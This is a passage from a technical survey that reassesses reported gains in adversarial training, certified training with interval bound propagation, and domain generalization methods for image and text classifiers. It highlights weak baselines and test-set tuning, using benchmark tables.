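On the largest network, additional images add about 9 points, whether they are real or generated. Network size helps less, and seems to help mainly when there are enough training images. With CIFAR-10 alone, WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.8%, 0.3 points below WideResNet-70-16. With additional images, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 adds about 3 points. The 18-layer network with generated images beats the largest network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The two papers' training recipes are not identical, so differences between rows are less certain than differences within a row.

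By 2026 the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard was 75.3%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took stock of its 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at this radius, the newest of which date from 2024. The leader is a WideResNet-94-16 with a technique called MeanSparse. (A figure caption in the same preprint puts the highest robust accuracy at 64%, but this must be a mistake, since the early-2022 list already had entries above 66%.)

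The leader is about 22 points ahead of early-stopped PGD training, but that gap doesn't measure progress in algorithms. Pan and Yao point out that top entries now use hundreds of millions of generated images and widely varying networks. They also cite earlier work led by Pan suggesting that generated images can resemble test images closely enough to inflate scores. A fair test of the algorithms would give PGD training the same images, network and compute as the leader.

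Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. The leading robust network classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Bunzel could compare 41 of the 98 robust networks with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture, and the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate.

### Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

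Most fast methods build on one-step adversarial training, which takes a single large step using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Papers on these methods usually claim that they match PGD training with less computation, and a weak PGD baseline makes that claim easier to support.

Single-step training had a bad reputation because accuracy under PGD attack can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images, while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. Robust overfitting, by contrast, sets in gradually and affects only new images.

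They suggest that the attack covers too little of the allowed range. A full-size step from the original image changes nearly every colour value by exactly plus or minus ε, so the network trains only on extreme changes and doesn't learn to resist smaller ones. Starting the step from a random point inside the limit fills in the range, and this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 44.0%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 2ε, which pushes the changes back out to the limit, returned it to 0%.

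Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. The PGD result they matched, 45.8%, was published in 2017 and came from a different network and a weaker attack. When they ran PGD training on their own network with the same modern speed-ups, such as a short learning-rate cycle and lower numerical precision, it reached 50.7%, which was 4.6 points better than the single-step method.

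Most of the time saved also came from the speed-ups. The 2017 code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware, and the single-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes. With the speed-ups, PGD training reached the same accuracy in 17.5 minutes, so the single step made training 2.8 times as fast, which is useful but far less than the roughly 800-fold total difference.

### The FastAT Benchmark

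Researchers have since proposed many ways to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao reimplemented 19 fast methods and PGD training in a single codebase, published in April 2026. They fixed the network, optimiser, 100-epoch schedule and data augmentation, and allowed no additional images. They chose checkpoints on a separate validation set and ran every method with three seeds. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across seeds, for both versions of PGD training and some of the fast methods. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

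| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 44 |
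| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 30 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 49 |

FGSM-RS is the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. FGSM-PGI starts each step from gradients saved earlier in training, and LIET removes label information during training. NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs for nearby images, ELLE pushes the loss to change linearly around each image, and FGSM-RS-CS is designed to make training converge more smoothly.

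On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no fast method beats PGD training with weight averaging. LIET is ahead by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the noise of three seeds. Against PGD training without averaging, 14 of the 19 fast methods score higher on CIFAR-10 and one ties. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without averaging, so the comparison without it is uneven. Their abstract's claim that single-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD training therefore depends heavily on which version is the baseline.

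The time saving remains. LIET comes within half a point of the averaged PGD network on CIFAR-10 and within 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and takes 33% to 40% of the time across the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is 2.7 times as fast, close to the speedup Wong and colleagues measured six years earlier. FGSM-RS-CS is even faster, taking about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10, but it loses 1.9 points.

Pan and Yao used identical settings but describe no separate search for each method, so the methods may not have been equally well tuned. NuAT has the highest score of any fast method on CIFAR-10 and the lowest of all on the other two datasets. The method may be fragile, or its own settings may have suited only CIFAR-10. Pan is also the first author of the papers that introduced two of the tested methods, LIET and FGSM-UAP, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

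Results vary much more across seeds for some fast methods than for PGD training, whose standard deviation never exceeds 0.23 points. ELLE's figures on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs near 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%. Under the 10-step PGD attack, ELLE averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5, so any collapsed network must have scored almost normally on it. Pan and Yao could not have caught the failure when choosing checkpoints, because they used the same attack.

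## Certified training with interval bounds and its successors

As the AutoAttack results showed, a network that withstands one attack may fail against a stronger one. Certified training avoids this problem by aiming for networks that a program can prove robust. Its basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), dates from 2018, and later methods reported steady improvements on it. Two reassessments have since tuned IBP and its successors under common conditions. They found that almost as many images could be proved robust with IBP as with its successors at large perturbation radii, but the successors kept most of their lead at small radii.

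### Certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the perturbation radius can alter a network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof, and certified error is 100% minus this share. Because a verifier may miss a proof that exists, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For example, one CIFAR-10 network discussed below has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an accuracy under attack of 67.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

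A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, but the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. Researchers therefore limit the time per image, often to 1,000 seconds. Incomplete verifiers are much faster, but their bounds, though correct, may be too loose to prove anything. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network.

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, and it correctly classified 72.41% of the test images under attack at radius 2/255. Their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

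### Interval bound propagation

IBP is the cheapest incomplete verifier. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take while the attacker varies the input. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that has two inputs and one output:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU, the usual nonlinear step in these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker can set each input anywhere between −1 and 1, IBP works through the layers in order:

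1. x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0 and 2.
3. y lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is never negative, whatever the attacker does. For a full-sized layer with weights W and offsets b, IBP represents the possible inputs as a box with centre c and half-width r. The output box has centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of every interval. At the last layer of a classifier, it takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong class. If all the differences are positive, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted class.

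The intervals are often too wide because IBP does not account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. IBP treats the two results as independent values that each range from −2 to 2, so its bounds on their sum are −4 and 4. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

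Because IBP is so cheap, researchers can run it at every training step and compute the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow. The true worst-case loss lies between two quantities they can calculate:

loss on the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

PGD training minimises the left-hand side, and IBP training minimises the right-hand side. The IBP loss pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes the network easy to verify but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). Recent papers use a 2021 version of IBP as their baseline. This version has a special initialisation, an extra penalty early in training, and batch normalisation (layers that rescale the network's internal values using their mean and spread in the current batch).

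### What the successors change

CROWN-IBP (2020) tightens the bounds. It uses IBP for the hidden layers, but to bound the final scores it replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it and traces the result back to the inputs. In the two-sums example, this recovers the correct range of −2 to 2.

However, tighter bounds do not usually produce better networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two earlier findings that help explain this. Tighter bounds make the loss jump abruptly as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. IBP training also moves a network towards weights for which the IBP intervals are nearly exact, so their looseness on arbitrary networks matters less.

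Later methods therefore kept the IBP intervals and relaxed the pressure they put on the weights:

- SABR (2023) finds an adversarial example with PGD and applies IBP only to a small box around it, instead of to everything the attacker could do.
- TAPS (2023) splits the network in two, with IBP for the first part and PGD for the second. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, applies the same split to SABR's small box.
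- MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP, where τ sets the share of IBP.

The training losses of these methods are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

### One codebase and one verifier

Researchers usually quoted their rivals' published scores instead of rerunning the methods, even when the verifier or time limit differed. The published scores were also the best of three seeds. Mao and colleagues put IBP, its successors and two forms of adversarial training into one codebase, and used the same seven-layer network, the same verifier, a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and one fixed seed for all of them. Two of the three researchers had helped develop TAPS, so they had no obvious interest in making IBP look good.

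They found that the published settings often led to strong overfitting. For each method they tuned the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, the balance between clean and robust loss, and the method's own settings, though they kept some published values to save computation.

Mao and colleagues also found two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalization. First, when a batch was too large to process at once, the program split it into parts and normalized each part with its own mean and spread instead of those of the whole batch. Small parts give poor estimates of both. Second, the mean and spread changed more than once before a single weight update. The program computed the clean loss with one set of statistics and the robust loss with another, in effect on two slightly different networks, so researchers could not properly train on a mixture of the two losses. Mao and colleagues set the statistics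 once per batch. They remark that only a careful reading of the code would have revealed either fault.

### Certified accuracy before and after tuning

The table compares IBP with whichever other method had the highest certified accuracy, first in the published results and then in the new runs. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, published | Best rival, published | Gap | IBP, tuned | Best rival, tuned | Gap |
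|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.39% | 0.44 | 98.26% | 98.52% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, tuned IBP beats every published score, including those of the methods that had claimed to improve on it. Mao and colleagues express the advantage of the best rival as a ratio of certified errors:

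(100 − IBP's certified accuracy) / (100 − rival's certified accuracy) − 1

This is 6.90/6.38 − 1, or 8.15%, with the published figures and 6.20/6.05 − 1, or 2.48%, with the tuned ones. The formula divides by the rival method's error, so it measures how much higher IBP's error is, although they call the result a reduction in error. As a percentage of IBP's error, the reduction falls from 7.5% to 2.4%. On either measure, about 70% of the claimed gain disappears.

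The remaining 0.15 points amount to 15 of the 10,000 test images. Over three seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% with a standard deviation of 0.10, and TAPS, the best competing method, averaged 93.90% with a standard deviation of 0.11. This 0.08-point difference is too small to show that any gain remains.

Most of IBP's improvement seems to come from the search rather than the repaired code. With the published settings, the new code gave 93.18%, only 0.08 points above the published score, and tuning added another 0.62. Mao and colleagues warn that the two effects can't be cleanly separated, because the repairs also made new settings available to the search. They also ran their code and an earlier codebase with the same settings on a five-layer network, and IBP's certified accuracy was 92.88% with their code and 81.81% with the earlier one. But they had chosen those settings using their own code, so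 the comparison favours it.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, by contrast, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrinks by about two points to 8.42, which is still many times the variation between seeds. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 78.82% against 67.49% for IBP. On Tiny-ImageNet, 96% of the published gap remains.

The tuned settings suggest why the radius matters so much. The best MTL-IBP network gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.01 at 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255 and on MNIST at 0.3. SABR's small box also grows, from a tenth of the training radius at 2/255 to seven tenths at 8/255. At the larger radii, the successors do best when they resemble IBP, which may explain why they certify about as many images as IBP does.

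The gain at 2/255 also depends on using a computationally intensive, complete verifier, which certifies 64.41% of images for the MTL-IBP network and 55.99% for the IBP-trained network. Verifying with IBP, which is faster, reverses the ranking, with only 0.62% of images certified for the MTL-IBP network and 54.22% for the IBP-trained network.

At 8/255, the certified accuracies are almost the same, but clean accuracy is 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP. Judging by these two networks, the newer method improves accuracy on unperturbed inputs without weakening the guarantees much, if at all.

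### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A researcher can usually gain clean accuracy by giving up some certified accuracy, so each method can produce a range of networks, and a paper that reports only one network shows only one point on that range. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the whole range. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

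Their results for IBP at radius 8/255 show how comparing against a single network can mislead. One of their IBP networks has a clean accuracy of 52.59% and a certified accuracy of 35.09%, which is 4.08 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.19 points lower in certified accuracy than the IBP network that Mao and colleagues reported. Against this network, MTL-IBP's lead in clean accuracy shrinks from almost 6 points to 1.7, and it leads by 0.3 points in certified accuracy. Most of the original lead came from the choice of an IBP network that gave up a lot of clean accuracy for very little certified accuracy.

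Kaulen and colleagues found the curves with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries the settings predicted to extend the front most. For each method and benchmark, they ran 100 trials with each of three seeds and merged the three fronts. The number of trials is comparable to that of Mao and colleagues' grid search, which took up to 250 evaluations. Fast incomplete verifiers scored the networks during the search, and a complete verifier then checked those on the front.

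Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and found that the tuned settings of Mao and colleagues were often still far from the best. The table pairs some of the earlier networks with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their own Pareto fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
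|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
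| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

SABR improved most on Tiny-ImageNet because the earlier search had missed the best sizes for its small box. Mao and colleagues had tried only the published size and larger values, ending with 0.4 of the radius, while Kaulen and colleagues' best networks used 0.001 or 0.002. With those settings, SABR comes within about 2 points of MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, after trailing it by almost 7, so the weak baseline in that comparison was one of the newer methods.

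IBP had a similar problem at 8/255. Training in the original IBP shifted gradually from the clean loss to the IBP loss, but later work had dropped this transition. In the IBP networks whose settings Kaulen and colleagues list, the clean loss still had a weight of more than 0.4 at the end of training. Mao and colleagues searched weights only up to 0.3.

The successors kept their lead at small radii after better tuning. On both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny-ImageNet, the joint front of all four methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. CROWN-IBP's deficit in certified accuracy shrank from about 7 points to under 4, partly because Kaulen and colleagues ran it without a shortcut that saves computation.

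At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best where clean accuracy is high, and one IBP network there reaches 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP are best where certified accuracy is high, with MTL-IBP reaching 35.74%. The differences are small throughout. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP reached 94.00%, compared with 93.95% for TAPS in the earlier study.

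The search trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could reach the front through a lucky run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds, some dominated others. They therefore treat improvements of less than 0.5 points over earlier results as insignificant, which rules out several in the table. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the fast verifiers' ranking also had a correlation of only 0.33 with the final ranking, so the search may have missed good MTL-IBP networks. If it did, the surviving gain at small radii is an underestimate.

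### Tuning on the test set

In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by how well the resulting networks scored on the test images. They call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to stay comparable with earlier work, including that of Mao and colleagues. To measure its effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then scored the chosen networks on the test set. At radius 2/255, the curves from tuning on the test set strictly dominated those from tuning on the validation set for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere.

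Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. They are certainly right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain. They held out a fifth of the images and do not describe retraining the chosen configurations on the full set, so some of the drop in performance may come from having less training data.

The inflation affects all the methods, so the absolute scores are more doubtful than the large gap at 2/255. But selection on the test set could easily produce differences of a few tenths of a point.

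### The hours behind a curve

Kaulen and colleagues ran complete verification on the selected networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. This took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR, while the searches had taken 237 and 227 hours. For IBP, the search took 96 hours and verification took 226, because fast methods had already settled most images.

Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut verification to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 hours for SABR, and left the fronts almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues report a more than tenfold reduction, but their figures give a factor of six to seven. On Tiny-ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to preserve the fronts, which cut verification time by about half. Reducing the number of trials degraded the fronts more. Fifty trials per seed often approximated them well, but some important improvements appeared only after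 75. A group with limited computing power should therefore lower the verification limit before reducing the number of trials.

### Newer successors

Researchers have since tried adding a teacher, a second network trained with PGD that the certified network learns to imitate. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reran the baseline, a close relative of MTL-IBP, and trained it six times with the teacher and six times without. At 2/255, the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the noise. De Palma suggests that standard ReLU networks may have reached a fundamental limit at 8/255, since networks designed to restrict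 how fast their output can change do better there.

Melis and colleagues train the certified network to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its internal features. They report certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than with feature matching in a shared setup.

Even a carefully repeated comparison like De Palma's tests the new method against only one configuration of the old one. At 2/255, one of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues found has a clean accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%, practically the same as De Palma's network with a teacher. SABR, a 2023 method, may therefore already provide most of the improvement with enough tuning. This does not show that the teacher is useless, because the SABR figures come from a single run selected on the test set, and the verifiers and time limits differed.

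## Ordinary training against domain generalization methods

Distribution shift can make a classifier fail even when nobody attacks it. Researchers in domain generalization try to prevent this. They train a network on several sources of data, called domains, and test it on a domain left out of training. They might train on paintings, cartoons and sketches, then test on photographs.

The simple method ignores the domains. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the examples from all the sources and minimises the average loss:

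min_f (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers have published dozens of methods that use domain labels to improve on ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A 2020 reassessment found that none of the eight it tested clearly outperformed carefully tuned ERM. Some later methods beat ERM, but much of their gain comes from averaging weights and using stronger pretrained networks.

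### Two purpose-built rivals

Suppose a network has to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the class correctly for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Shape predicts it correctly for only 75% in both, because some labels are wrong. Over the pooled data, colour predicts the class correctly 85% of the time, so ERM relies mainly on colour. If that figure drops to 10% in a new domain, the network fails there, while one that used shape would still score 75%.

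Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to avoid such failures. IRM divides the network into a part φ that extracts features and a linear classifier w on top. It looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training domain:

min_{φ,w} Σ_d R_d(w ∘ φ), provided that w minimises R_d(w ∘ φ) in every domain d

Here R_d is the average loss in domain d. Shape satisfies the condition, but colour violates it because the best classifier using colour would be 90% confident in one domain and 80% in the other. In practice, researchers replace the strict condition with a penalty and have to choose its weight. IRM was meant to produce a network that ignores unstable cues and so keeps working when they change.

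Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the same year, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

min_f max_q Σ_g q_g · R_g(f)

The weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Training gradually shifts weight towards groups with high loss. The loss on any mixture of the training groups is a weighted average of their losses, so it cannot exceed the loss of the worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore protects against a change in the groups' proportions, but not against a new domain. In the digit example, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in both training domains and shape only 75%, so group DRO would also produce a model that relies on colour.

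### Choosing a network without target data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with IRM, group DRO and six other methods. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious interest in making IRM look bad. Their software, DomainBed, became a standard benchmark.

It included seven datasets. Two use altered MNIST digits. The domains differ in angle in Rotated MNIST, and in how colour relates to the label in Colored MNIST, as in the example above. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with styles such as sketches and clip art. DomainNet is the largest of the five datasets not based on MNIST, with about 587,000 images in 345 classes, while PACS has about 10,000 images in seven classes.

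Each domain served in turn as the target. For every method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random configurations, then repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, seeds and data splits. This took 45,900 training runs.

A researcher with 20 trained networks usually picks the one with the highest validation accuracy. This is unreliable here because validation images held out from the training domains share the quirks of those domains, which the test images may lack. In the digit example, a network that uses colour scores 85% on the validation images and one that uses shape scores 75%, so the researcher picks the colour network and gets 10% on the target. Even if one of IRM's 20 trials had produced the shape network, this procedure would have discarded it.

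A few labelled images from the target would reveal the mistake, but then the target would no longer be unseen. Any choice made without them rests on an assumption about how the target relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalization method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing hyperparameters. They tested three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the network with the best accuracy on held-out images from all the training domains. It assumes that the target resembles them.
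- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains each configuration several times, omitting a different training domain each time. It picks the configuration with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrains it on all of them. It assumes that the training domains and the target are all draws from one wider population of domains.
- Oracle selection uses validation images from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid benchmark. To limit the advantage, they checked only the final checkpoint of each of the 20 configurations.

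### ERM and its rivals in DomainBed

The table gives accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup (blends images across domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG (meta-learning) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
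| CORAL (matches feature statistics) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN (matches features adversarially) | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN (DANN within each class) | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No rival beat ERM by more than 0.9 points under any of the rules. ERM also exceeded the best published averages on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but this is weaker evidence because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers did. They note that rival methods might improve with the same techniques.

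IRM and group DRO trail ERM in the first column mostly because of DomainNet, where they score 35.7% and 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%. Training on DomainNet was probably too short. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) tripled the number of steps there, and ERM's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. The short training may have hurt slower-learning methods more, so DomainBed is better evidence that the other methods brought no gain than that they did harm.

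On Colored MNIST, IRM's gain over ERM depends on whether models are selected using the target domain. With training-domain validation, ERM scores 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With oracle selection on the target domain, they score 58.5% and 70.2%. A paper that tuned IRM on the target and ERM on the training domains would report a gain of 18.2 points. If it tuned both on the target, the gain would be 11.7 points, and if it tuned both on the training domains, there would be no gain. IRM seems to produce some networks that rely less on colour, but they cannot be identified using only the training domains.

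*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that misleading correlations in the validation images may have lowered the rivals' scores in DomainBed, and proposes its own selection rule for this reason. The objection clearly applies to Colored MNIST. But even with oracle selection, the best rival leads ERM by only 0.5 points on average, so better selection would probably not have changed the overall result much.

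Information about the target can also leak in when researchers use earlier results to narrow their search ranges. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much oracle selection helps on four sets of three target domains. Oracle selection added between 0.07 and 1.26 points, as much as many of the differences in the table. When they had to choose one network for all three targets instead of one for each, the advantage shrank by 35% to 79%. Mucsányi and colleagues call benchmarking domain generalization contradictory because every evaluation on a target domain uses that domain.

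### Balancing the data instead of reweighting the loss

Group DRO is better suited to a related problem, where all the groups appear in the training data but some are rare. For this problem, researchers measure worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair. The training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so a network can have high average accuracy while misclassifying many of the blond men.

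In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether balancing the data would work as well as the specialised methods. They either discarded examples until all groups were equally large (subsampling) or drew examples from small groups more often (reweighting). They also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels for the training data. One of the specialised methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), does not need these labels either. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second network on data that repeats the examples the first one misclassified.

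Each method got 50 random configurations per dataset, with five runs of each. Besides CelebA, the datasets were Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (toxic online comments). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
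|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

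Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences are within the noise. Subsampling also uses very little data. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so the balanced training set has 224 of the original 4,795. An epoch took about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

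Class balancing is less reliable. Class reweighting matches or beats JTT on every dataset, within the noise, but discarding examples to balance the classes averaged only 69.6%, below ERM. Discarding can easily remove the few examples from a rare group.

Group DRO's 8.4-point lead on MultiNLI is too large to dismiss. The misleading cue there is a negation such as "never" in the second sentence, which makes a contradiction more likely. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one, so the network has to learn other features too. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much data to remove this mild correlation, while group DRO can adjust its weights more flexibly. They also fixed the step size for group DRO's weights rather than tuning it, so its advantage may be slightly underestimated.

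Subsampling depends less on regularization than the other methods. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, it lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and group reweighting 12. A large network can eventually fit every training example regardless of how the examples are weighted, and then the weights hardly matter, but discarding examples changes what the network has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a simple linear classifier if extreme values are common in the data, because a larger group contains more extreme examples, which can pull the decision boundary out of place.

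As in DomainBed, the results depended heavily on the data used for model selection. All the scores above come from networks chosen with a validation set that had group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Both drops are about twice the 7-point difference between the two methods. A team that can get only a few group labels would therefore do better to use them in the validation set.

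### Weight averaging and a stronger baseline

Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD), the method of Cha and colleagues, improved more clearly on ERM. It averages the network's weights from every update between the point where the validation loss first stops improving and the point where it has clearly begun to rise. The average tends to lie in the middle of a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Cha and colleagues argue that such a network is less affected when a new domain changes the loss slightly.

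On the five DomainBed datasets other than the altered digits, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy. Cha and colleagues claim a gain of 3.6 points over the published ERM average of 63.3%, but they trained three times as long on DomainNet. When they reran ERM with the longer training, it averaged 64.2%, which cuts the gain to 2.7 points. SWAD still leads by 2.4 points when compared with the better of the two ERM scores on each dataset.

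SWAD improves ordinary training, much as weight averaging helped PGD training. It uses domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into a batch, so its gain does not support the earlier domain generalization methods. Adding CORAL, which uses the labels to match features, raised the average by only another 0.4 points.

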